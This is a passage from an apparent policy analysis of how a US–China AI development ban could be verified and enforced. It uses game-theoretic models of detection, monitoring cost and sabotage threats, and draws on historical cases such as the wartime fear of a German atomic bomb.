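Algorithmic progress weakens the reassurance further, because a hidden program would need fewer chips each year. At the threefold yearly improvement cited in the draft treaty, a project that requires 100,000 H100s today would require about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in a little over four. Unless the ban's limits on research slowed this progress, a project that is difficult to hide today would shrink to a size that satellites would probably miss.

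Suppose progress reduces the chance of discovery from 60 percent in the first year to 40 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. After three years without a discovery, the president's suspicion would be 2.1 percent, compared with 0.7 percent if the chance had stayed at 60 percent. If dangerous programs became so small that searchers had only a 5 percent chance of finding one in a year, a year without a discovery would lower a 10 percent suspicion to just 9.5 percent.

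## How likely must detection be to deter a cheat and reassure a rival?

The American president can never be certain that China has no secret program, so he has to decide how thorough a search must be. American officials faced a similar question over the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. According to the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, verification had to reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary." *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets much the same standard for AI, under which inspectors should ideally discover a violation before the cheat gains any meaningful advantage.

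The CIA statement added that the ability to detect and respond would deter the Soviets from cheating. But deterring a cheat and reassuring an honest rival can require very different chances of detection. A one-in-three chance of discovery may be enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a state that complies would still have a two-in-three chance of missing a program that its rival starts anyway.

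The preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says that total certainty is unobtainable and warns that disagreements about verification often hide disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. Putting a number on the chance of detection helps to separate the two, because anyone who calls 60 percent inadequate then has to explain what purpose it is inadequate for.

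### What a cheat stands to win

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study treaties that would rely on a special processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove to foreigners how the chip's owner had used it. They include a simple model of when such a treaty would hold. Two powers keep the treaty, one of them considers violating it in secret, and both race once the violation comes to light. The model has four terms:

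- U(C) is the value of a treaty that both sides keep. It equals 1, and the model measures everything else against it.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a loss of control or a great-power war.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the state that cheats first goes on to win. It is close to 0.5 if the rival finds out quickly, and higher if the cheat has time to build a lead.

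Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0, so a cheat's expected utility is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). Cheating is not worthwhile if this is below 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat's chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. They think good verification could make such high odds very unlikely. But the threshold depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 0.56, and a cheat needs only slightly better than even odds. If the chance of catastrophe were also one third, the threshold would rise back to 0.75.

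If the danger is great enough, cheating is worse than keeping the treaty, even for a cheat who is sure to win. If the treaty is worth 1 and winning is worth U(W), that cheat expects U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), which is below 1 when P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W). This threshold is one third if winning is worth 1.5, and three quarters if it is worth 4. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their own inequality and is correct only when U(W) is 2. For a U(W) of 4, their printed formula puts the threshold at 25 percent, but at that level of danger a cheat who was sure to win would still expect three times the value of the treaty.

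We can convert the model's chance that a cheat wins into a chance of detection if we assume that a cheat always wins the race when nobody finds the program in time, and wins half the time when somebody does. Keeping the chance of winning below 0.74 then requires a 52 percent chance of detection. If winning is worth 2, the required chance of detection rises to 89 percent.

Both figures come from a general rule. In the notation used earlier, C is the payoff of a kept ban, T of advancing while the rival complies and R of an open race. If a cheat who is found out ends up in an open race, the chance of detection has to be at least

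(T − C) / (T − R).

The numerator is what the cheat gains by getting away with it, and the denominator is what he loses by being caught. Here T is 1.35 and R is 0.675.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, so their model makes racing look somewhat worse than it is. If losing to a rival is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the chance of detection needed to deter a cheat rises from 52 to 78 percent, because the cheat then loses less by being caught.

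Aarne and Petrie also compare two ways of using their processors. The chips could report what their owners do with them, or they could block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie expect a treaty based on reports to be more stable in most cases, even though blocking sounds safer. If chips blocked forbidden work and a state found a way to unlock its own, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the rival might need a long time to unlock them. If chips only report, the rival can resume work at once. But every other chip also becomes available for forbidden work at the same moment, so the race that follows could be very fast.

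### How much monitoring would both sides buy?

Aarne and Petrie's model leaves out the cost of verification. Gan, whose model of a follower catching up with a halted leader came up earlier, includes it in a game between two countries that have agreed to a 36-month pause. His payoffs are:

| | Rival complies | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **State advances** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

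To get these numbers, Gan values a country's survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The two countries split control equally if both comply or both race. He sets the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. He then subtracts 0.8 for developing AI or 0.2 for pausing. If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

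This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0 each, although both could have had 2.5. Monitoring changes this in three steps:

1. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds. If its rival finds the program in time and restarts its own, the cheat ends up in an open race and loses 1.5 compared with the kept pause. By the rule above, a detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, makes cheating no better than complying.
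2. The discovery has to come within the response window, which lasts w months. Gan assumes that discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 percent, m must be at least ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w, or 0.383/w. With a window of 12 months, that is 0.032 per month.
3. Each country pays 27 units for each unit of m. It will accept the agreement only if what remains of the 2.5 is at least as good as the 1.0 it would get from racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 per month.

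Any monthly detection rate between 0.032 and 0.056 supports the pause, and both countries prefer the lowest because it costs the least. At that rate, monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a secret program, but it still deters cheating because the cheat has much more to lose than to gain. However, racing also remains an equilibrium, because if each country expects the other to cheat, both will.

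Most of these inputs are invented. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and he also chose the catastrophe risks and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The 12-month window is a judgment taken from another source. For his simulations, Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18-month transition to AI that surpasses top experts from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered both figures only "for the sake of example."

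In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a recorded discussion of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center. If that is right, money is unlikely to limit how closely inspectors watch declared sites. But these figures exclude the cost of searching for hidden sites and what an army loses by letting foreigners look around its bases. Gan leaves that loss out of his game, though he cites research that attributes the rarity of arms control to it.

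The game also assumes that every discovery is genuine. If a country that complies still has a 10 percent chance of being falsely accused and setting off a race, complying is worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 32 to 39 percent. A search that finds more secret programs but also accuses more innocent governments might therefore deter less.

### Would the other side really restart?

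Discovery hurts the cheat only if the rival responds. Gan allows one response, restarting development, though a state might also try sabotage. By the time the president learns of a Chinese program, he has already paid for the monitoring. He must choose between joining a dangerous race, which is worth R to him, and waiting while China advances, which is worth S. His threat to restart is credible only if R is greater than S. This requires the strategic control he would recover, weighted by the chance of surviving the race, to outweigh the cost of development and the added risk to everything else he values. In Gan's example the gain is 1.2 and the loss is 0.8, so he restarts.

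With the other numbers unchanged, a president who put the chance of catastrophe in a two-country race above 53 percent would rather wait. Chinese leaders who knew this would have no reason to fear discovery, so better monitoring would not deter them.

The danger of losing control can still make cheating unattractive. On Gan's payoffs, if a lone program carries more than a 34 percent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worse than complying even with no chance of discovery. The worst case for a ban is a rival that thinks a lone program is fairly safe and a president who thinks a race would be deadly.

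Gan runs into this problem when he replaces the game's mild risks with those of his own simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At first the threat to restart the race isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Monitoring can then support the pause, but only until month 10.4. If he lowers the risk to 28 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that monitoring can support it for only a few days. The agreement works best if governments want to avoid a race but think it survivable enough that a threat to restart it is credible.

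Aarne and Petrie mention a gentler response. If both sides still want the treaty after a violation, the cheat could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. They recognize this would be hard, since finding one secret data center raises the suspicion that there are others.

### Why deterrence may not reassure

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a Chinese government that calculates as Gan assumes. If it cheats anyway, its program has a 68 percent chance of catching up before anyone finds it. Cheating can be a bad gamble even if it usually succeeds, just as a one-in-three chance of prison might deter a burglar who would probably get away with it.

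With the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, the chance of discovering an attempt within 12 months is 49 percent, which lowers the attempt's chance of success from 68 percent to about 50 percent. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would take a rate of 0.19 discoveries per month, and each country would pay more than three times what it gains from the pause.

The president can therefore relax only if he is confident that China will not try. A Chinese leader might try because dominance is worth more to him personally than to his country, or because he doubts that Americans would restart. He might also overestimate how easy his program is to hide. If the true chance of detection is 40 percent but he believes it is 20 percent, he cheats, and he will probably succeed.

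The 32 percent also assumes that each country is certain the other is complying. Once the president has some suspicion, he has a second reason to build, which is to avoid being overtaken. If q is the chance he gives to Chinese cheating, and each country is equally likely to discover the other's program, he should comply only if the chance of detection is at least

(q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − C)) / (q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − R)).

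With no suspicion, the formula reduces to the earlier rule. The table applies it to Gan's payoffs, first with his value for S and then with an S of −25. The lower value makes being overtaken as bad, relative to an open race, as it was in the president's earlier example, where S was −100.

| President's suspicion that China is cheating | Detection needed if S = 0.6 | Detection needed if S = −25 |
|---|---|---|
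| 0% | 32% | 32% |
| 1% | 32% | 39% |
| 5% | 32% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 83% |

The middle column hardly changes because Gan makes being overtaken only slightly worse than an open race. His example therefore includes the temptation to cheat but very little of the fear that a rival will cheat. A president who has that fear, and who sees a 5 percent chance that China is cheating, would comply only if detection were at least 58 percent likely. Both countries would pay for monitoring that makes it 49 percent likely, so he would build his own program, even though that monitoring would deter a China that trusted him.

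Deterrence can still reassure him indirectly, because his suspicion should fall if he believes that Chinese leaders see cheating as not worth the risk. At the highest rate of monitoring that both would buy, he can comply as long as his suspicion is below about 2.7 percent. Chinese leaders have to make the same calculation about him.

### A window that shrinks

All these percentages refer to detection within the response window, so a search that is good enough for a long window may be useless for a short one. The next table shows the shortest windows in which various searches would deter a cheat, given Gan's payoffs, and reassure the fearful president whose suspicion is 5 percent. It assumes a constant chance of discovery over time and ignores the cost.

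| Chance of finding a program within a year | Window needed to deter (32%) | Window needed to reassure (58%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 months | 4.5 months |
| 60% | 5 months | 11 months |
| 30% | 13 months | 2.4 years |
| 10% | 3.6 years | 8.2 years |

In Gan's model, the time a rival's secret program would need to catch the halted leader shrinks during the pause, even while everyone complies. Computing capacity keeps doubling every six months while both countries' AI stays where it was, so a program that starts later begins from the same point with more computing power. It would need 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two.

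As the window shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive. Both countries will pay for it only while the window is at least 6.9 months, and the window falls below that length at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it. By then, an attempted breakout would have a 68 percent chance of success even with the most monitoring they would pay for, up from 51 percent at the start.

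The time a rival would need to catch up by cheating can shrink without any visible change in who is ahead. A treaty that required cheating to be discovered within a year would seem adequate on the first day, when the rival needs 12 months to catch up. But suppose the rival started cheating at month 12, when it needed less than nine months to take the lead. Inspectors who caught it ten months later would meet the treaty's standard, but the rival would already have been ahead for more than a month.

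Here is how far the date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month at which monitoring supports the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Transition to AI that surpasses top experts takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

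With monitoring at half the price, the limit of 31.8 months is good news, because the 36-month pause would end before a secret program started after that point could catch up.

A ban that capped chip production would make the window shrink more slowly, and a hidden program would have trouble getting new chips anyway. But better algorithms could have much the same effect as more chips. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate cited in the draft treaty, the effect would be like doubling the computing about every seven and a half months. The window would then shrink almost as quickly as in Gan's model, even with no new chips. A lasting ban therefore depends on limiting research into algorithms, which inspectors would find the hardest work to detect.

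### When the rivals are nearly equal

In Gan's main example, about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. If that share is only 41 percent, the follower catches up in 7.6 months instead of 12, and monitoring supports the pause for just two and a half months. A rival that is six months behind but has as much computing as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries would never agree to pay for that much monitoring at the original price, but they would at half the price.

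If the two countries are level and any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. If a cheat needs a larger lead, the honest country has some time to respond:

| Head start a cheat needs, in months of full-speed progress | Last month at which monitoring supports the pause |
|---|---|
| 6 | The pause never starts |
| 9 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12.4 |
| 18 | 22.8 |

Whether a ban between equals can last thus depends largely on how big a lead one side needs to dominate the other, which nobody knows. On these numbers, such a ban would probably fail if a six-month lead were decisive, but would be much more likely to last if domination required a finished superintelligence.

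Each country's expectations of a race also matter. If the leader would end up with 60 percent of the control after an open race instead of half, and the pause preserves that division, the follower gains less from complying and is more tempted to cheat. Monitoring then supports the pause for only 2.9 months. The leader, in turn, can expect more from racing than from signing. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning an open race expects 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the treaty. They suggest that the country behind could offer concessions. In this example, a concession worth 8 percent of the treaty's value would close the gap.

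### Buying more time

Making the pause more valuable can extend it. Gan considers a term that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking that it does. In his simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. When he applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10 percent risk, C rises from 2.5 to 2.6 and monitoring supports the pause until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The term is worth having as long as it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

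Matched safety research helps more with deterrence than with reassurance. It makes the pause more valuable, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 32 to about 27 percent. But if the countries cut monitoring to that level to save money, an attempted breakout would succeed about 73 percent of the time.

Another approach is to end the pause before the window gets too short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed term, after which a new organization would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. On Gan's numbers, a two-year pause would avoid the problem, because a program that started after about month 16 or 17 could not catch up before the pause ended. But renewing the pause would not restore the original window, because both countries would still have the chips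 they had added.

Plan A tries to deny both sides those chips if the deal collapses. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the two sides would then destroy the computing capacity built since the deal began. Each could hold kill switches for the other's new data centers, or both could build theirs in third countries where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This would protect the window against a state that openly seized its declared chips, but it would not address undeclared chips.

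*AI breakout time*, a proposal published on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, would set an AI pause's limits on models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The limits would tighten if a better algorithm leaked. The proposal is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb.

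A longer window would improve both deterrence and reassurance. At the highest rate of monitoring that both of Gan's countries would accept, the chance of finding a program in time rises from 49 percent with a one-year window to 74 percent with two years and 86 percent with three. A two-year window would satisfy even the fearful president with a 10 percent suspicion.

Getting that much time might require destroying existing models. The proposal's author believes that AI able to improve itself without human help is only one to two years away at the current pace, and would therefore destroy at least the strongest models, including GPT-6. Governments would also have to estimate the window correctly, which is harder than it was with Iran because each advance in AI speeds up the next, while each pound of enriched uranium takes about as much work as the last. The author would rather aim for three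 years and get one than aim for one and get four months. By Gan's numbers, one year is enough to deter a rival that trusts the president, but too short to reassure a president who has a 5 percent suspicion and greatly fears being overtaken.

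## Could threats of sabotage or force take the place of trust?

If American intelligence found a forbidden training run on a Chinese army base, the president would still have to decide how to respond, and Chinese leaders would have tried to predict his decision before they started. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", he wrote that even near-certain detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

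*Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) summarizes why Iklé expected governments to hesitate after detecting a violation. The injured state might care more about its long-term policies than about a violation that had already succeeded. It would need evidence that the public accepted as authoritative and impartial. World opinion might turn against the violator, but people would soon forget. Sanctions would be hard to keep up and work better on a cautious violator than on an adventurous one.

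Iklé also distinguished two military responses. A restorative response puts both sides back where they would have been without a treaty. It deters weakly, because the violator gains if nobody notices and is no worse off than before if somebody does ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). A punitive response goes beyond restoring the balance and aims to leave the violator worse off through a military build-up. But the injured state then has to pay for the build-up and live with a more dangerous rivalry.

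In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating responds by restarting AI development. This restorative response deters cheating in the model only because both countries much prefer the pause to a race. A government that sees little difference between the two has little to fear from being caught.

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied four detected violations, by Weimar and Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. Fear of a response prevented none of them, and only the Soviet case ended peacefully with the violation resolved. Because they chose only cases in which someone had cheated, their study can't show how often deterrence works. Their explanation is that in three of the four cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other side cared about stopping it. The National Institute for Public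 Policy (2026), which published their study and is skeptical of arms control, adds that the U.S. government tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. A secret superintelligence program might provoke a stronger response, because the complying state could believe its survival was at stake.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect states to sabotage threatening projects, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state could escalate in five steps:

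1. Its spies read a developer's internal messages and learn what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders covertly damage the project, for instance by corrupting its data so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling systems of data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centers.
5. The state threatens targets unrelated to AI, or widens the conflict.

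Hendrycks and colleagues believe rivals already face this threat, whether or not anyone announces it. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and insiders could still reach it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is lax and that powerful states could cut off their chip supplies for months or years.

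If they are right, a state doesn't need its own superintelligence program to avoid being overtaken. The president could keep the ban and stop the Chinese program when he found it. He would also have more time to act than if he had to restart American development. A restart has to begin early enough to catch up, while sabotage can work until the rival's AI can protect itself or its owner. A president who thought a race too deadly to restart might still carry out a threat of sabotage.

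Sabotage may deter cheating less well than the threat of a race, however. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, objected that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. Iklé made the same point about restorative responses. In Gan's game, a cheat whose program is sabotaged could still enjoy the benefits of the pause but would have wasted 0.6 on development, ending up with 1.9 instead of 2.5. The chance of successful sabotage must be at least 54 percent to deter him, while a 32 percent chance of detection is enough if discovery sets off a race.

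Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that continues its project. Protecting the project against sabotage uses up resources, which slows it down. A government that ignores repeated warnings also reveals its intentions, and its rivals can then justify harsher measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue if it expected all this.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two in a formal model. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

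(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a cost that the attacker pays either way. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth at least 102 when π is one half, and 910 when π is one tenth. In the model's AI race, the loser has no way to retaliate, so the leader has no such damage to fear. That result assumes that the winner dominates completely, which is disputed. But it is compatible with MAIM, because a saboteur tries to stop the project before anyone wins.

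### A target that nobody has found

The president can't sabotage a program he doesn't know about. In his earlier example, being overtaken had a payoff of −100 and he saw a 5 percent chance that China was cheating. With those numbers, he should comply only if he has at least a 63 percent chance of both finding and stopping a Chinese program, assuming that a successful attack leaves him as well off as an open race. If a successful attack instead left him as well off as a kept ban, he would still need a 60 percent chance.

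Better weapons can't make up for poor detection. If a leader has a 60 percent chance of finding a rival's secret program in time and an 80 percent chance of disabling it once he finds it, his chance of stopping it is only 48 percent, so he should still build his own.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. This is probably true of the largest sites but not of a few thousand chips on an army base. Their argument against burying data centers also concerns only the world's largest supercomputer, and they acknowledge that smaller underground sites are easier to cool. They were considering a race, in which a serious contender needs enormous facilities, but a rival cheating on a ban could manage with a smaller and better hidden program.

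Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that even visible projects would be hard to judge. Counting chips and data centers can miss a better algorithm, which is why the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could come too quickly for intelligence agencies to recognize it in time, or in one of many scattered laboratories. More intensive spying might make matters worse, because the agents who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its secrets. Each government would have reasons to hide its work and spread false information about it.

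In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers an unrestrained race, but it doesn't help a president decide whether to comply with a ban. They also propose improving visibility through inspections and other transparency measures. These could help a great deal, but sabotage would then be a way to enforce what the inspectors find rather than a replacement for verification.

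Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with their critics about how quickly AI could reach superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the draft treaty's researchers, argued in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the scheme needs a stage of AI progress that rivals can observe and interrupt before it leads to superintelligence. By their account, he also warned that once AI systems take over AI research, they might reach superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt the work. Even then, a rival would first have to discover that the work had begun.

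A ban does solve one of MAIM's problems, the lack of a clear trigger for retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, a nuclear attack, whereas AI improves gradually. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify a war. They add that most people now see training an AI as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous. A treaty that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would give both sides a clearer line and make crossing it illegal.

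### Hitting the wrong site, or not hitting it hard enough

False alarms are more dangerous if the response is an attack. With the detection and false-alarm rates used earlier (60 and 10 percent) and a 5 percent prior chance that the rival is cheating, only about one alarm in four would be genuine. A president who attacked after every alarm would usually hit an honest country.

In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a superintelligence project. He also describes how each side's fear of such mistakes could increase the other's. If Beijing expects Washington to attack as soon as a breakthrough looks close, it has a reason to attack first, and Washington knows this. An inspection could clear up many false alarms before anyone attacked. But an honest government might hesitate to show inspectors its secret sites if it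 feared its rival would later use what they learned to choose targets.

An attack on a real program might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild a destroyed data center, move training elsewhere, or spread it over many locations. It could also put a military program in a hardened underground site, which is easier if the program is small. Bombing hundreds of small sites across China would be hard to distinguish from starting a war. Even a strike that destroyed every chip might leave copies of the trained model and the people who know how to improve it.

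Covert cyberattacks seem better suited to this kind of program. One corrupted piece of software could spoil a training run at every site that used it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim might never suspect sabotage. A government that had denied having the program would also find it awkward to complain. But if that government thinks its own engineers made a mistake, the attack delays the program without deterring the government, which may try again.

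### Would a president attack a nuclear power?

A threat of force works best if the honest state would rather risk war than be overtaken, and the cheating state would rather give up its program than risk war. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments can count on these preferences. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Given that risk, China might prefer to let an American program continue. An American president would face the same choice about a program in China.

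If the president considers war as bad as being overtaken, he should attack only if the chance that the program is real and the attack stops it exceeds the chance that the attack leads to war. After an unconfirmed alarm, there is a 24 percent chance that the program is real. If an attack would stop a real program 80 percent of the time, he should accept at most a 19 percent risk of war. If war would be five times as bad as being overtaken, he should accept at most 4 percent. If inspectors confirmed the program, these limits would rise to 80 and 16 percent.

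Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to act as they understand superintelligence better. They regard a bid for total dominance as close to an act of war, and sabotage as self-defense. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. But unlike Iran, China could respond with nuclear weapons. A country cheating on the ban could also threaten massive retaliation against any attack on its program, a policy that Wildeford and Delaney consider for the United States.

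The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cited both Abecassis and Hendrycks for "different views."

### Force under a treaty

In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky proposed using force to uphold an international agreement, not as a substitute for one. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of his book with Soares, puts this idea into legal language. Its limits on training and chips are much the same as those in Scher and colleagues' draft, but it has a council of 15 countries.

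Under this version, the president would first ask China about the army base. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If he was still suspicious, he could ask the council for a challenge inspection, which needs only a majority vote, so China could not veto it. But China would have a say in which inspectors came.

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make China give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions." These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying them by military force. A state with credible evidence could also take these actions without waiting for the council, but unless the matter was urgent, the state would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both China and the United States have a veto.

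The draft tries to keep an attack from growing into a war. The attacker may act only to stop the forbidden work, and may not seize territory or overthrow the government. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measured action. The council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalize any that was unnecessary or disproportionate.

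These rules address some of Iklé's worries. An international inspectorate could produce evidence that other countries trusted, and governments would have agreed beforehand on what justified a response. But the promise not to retaliate is least reliable where it matters most. A government with a secret program has already broken the treaty, and an innocent one that has just lost a data center may not consider the attack measured.

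The draft also bars the president from simply restarting American training, since he would then violate the treaty himself. As in Scher and colleagues' draft, he would need 12 months to leave lawfully and would lose his large chip clusters, and other states could still attack any later attempt to build superintelligence. In Gan's main example, the notice period alone would use up the whole response window.

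That restriction makes sense if a second superintelligence program would only add to the danger. But if the president's attack failed, or he was too afraid of nuclear war to order one, the treaty would leave him no lawful way to catch up. A president who feared Chinese dominance more than losing control of an AI would probably restart his country's program anyway.

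## What happened when states feared a rival's secret weapons program?

Earlier leaders have faced this problem. The United States began building the atomic bomb because it feared a German one. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while it was expanding its own program, and it told its scientists that the Americans were cheating too. American and Soviet negotiators spent five years trying to ban nuclear tests but could not agree on how to detect secret underground ones. Historians can now compare much of what these governments feared with what their rivals were doing, although many Soviet records are still closed.

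### The German bomb

Several physicists who urged the United States and Britain to build an atomic bomb had fled Europe, and they had good reasons to worry about a German bomb. Scientists in Nazi Germany had been the first to split uranium, in 1938, and the Nobel Prize winner Werner Heisenberg was still working there. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many people believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead.

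American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, as their own program was moving from research to production. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943." He had no intelligence about the German program, but assumed that German scientists were as good as American ones and might have started earlier. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American program.

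Compton was right that the Germans understood the possibilities. But they decided in 1942 that a bomb would take an immense effort, which Germany could hardly manage during the war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They continued a small research program on reactors.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb program was making no real progress. It could easily account for Heisenberg's movements, and it saw no sign of the industrial effort that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while some reports still suggested otherwise. Hardly any search could have met that standard. Groves acted as if even a tiny chance that Germany was building a bomb justified continuing the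 project.

American investigators on a mission code-named Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. They examined documents and laboratories, interviewed scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time," according to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring, after Allied troops had seized the German materials and scientists.

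The American project continued anyway. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had come to its laboratory at Los Alamos to help deter Hitler from using a bomb. When it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. No other scientist there did the same. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from an article he wrote in 1985, Rotblat says his colleagues' most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. The laboratory's intelligence chief had a file accusing Rotblat of spying. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving.

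Groves may have had other reasons for wanting the bomb well before Alsos reported. Four decades later, Rotblat recalled hearing him say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat did not claim to have his exact words. Other officials were also changing how they described the project. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was speaking of that race in the past tense. By then the bomb had other uses, so good news about Germany gave the project's leaders little reason to stop.

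The Germans had made the opposite mistake. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces conversations among captured German physicists on the day they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that some dilettante in America had bluffed his own government, and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker doubted that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. Compton and the Germans both assumed that others saw the bomb as they did. Compton thought it was worth building quickly, and the Germans thought it was impractical.

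### The Soviet biological weapons program

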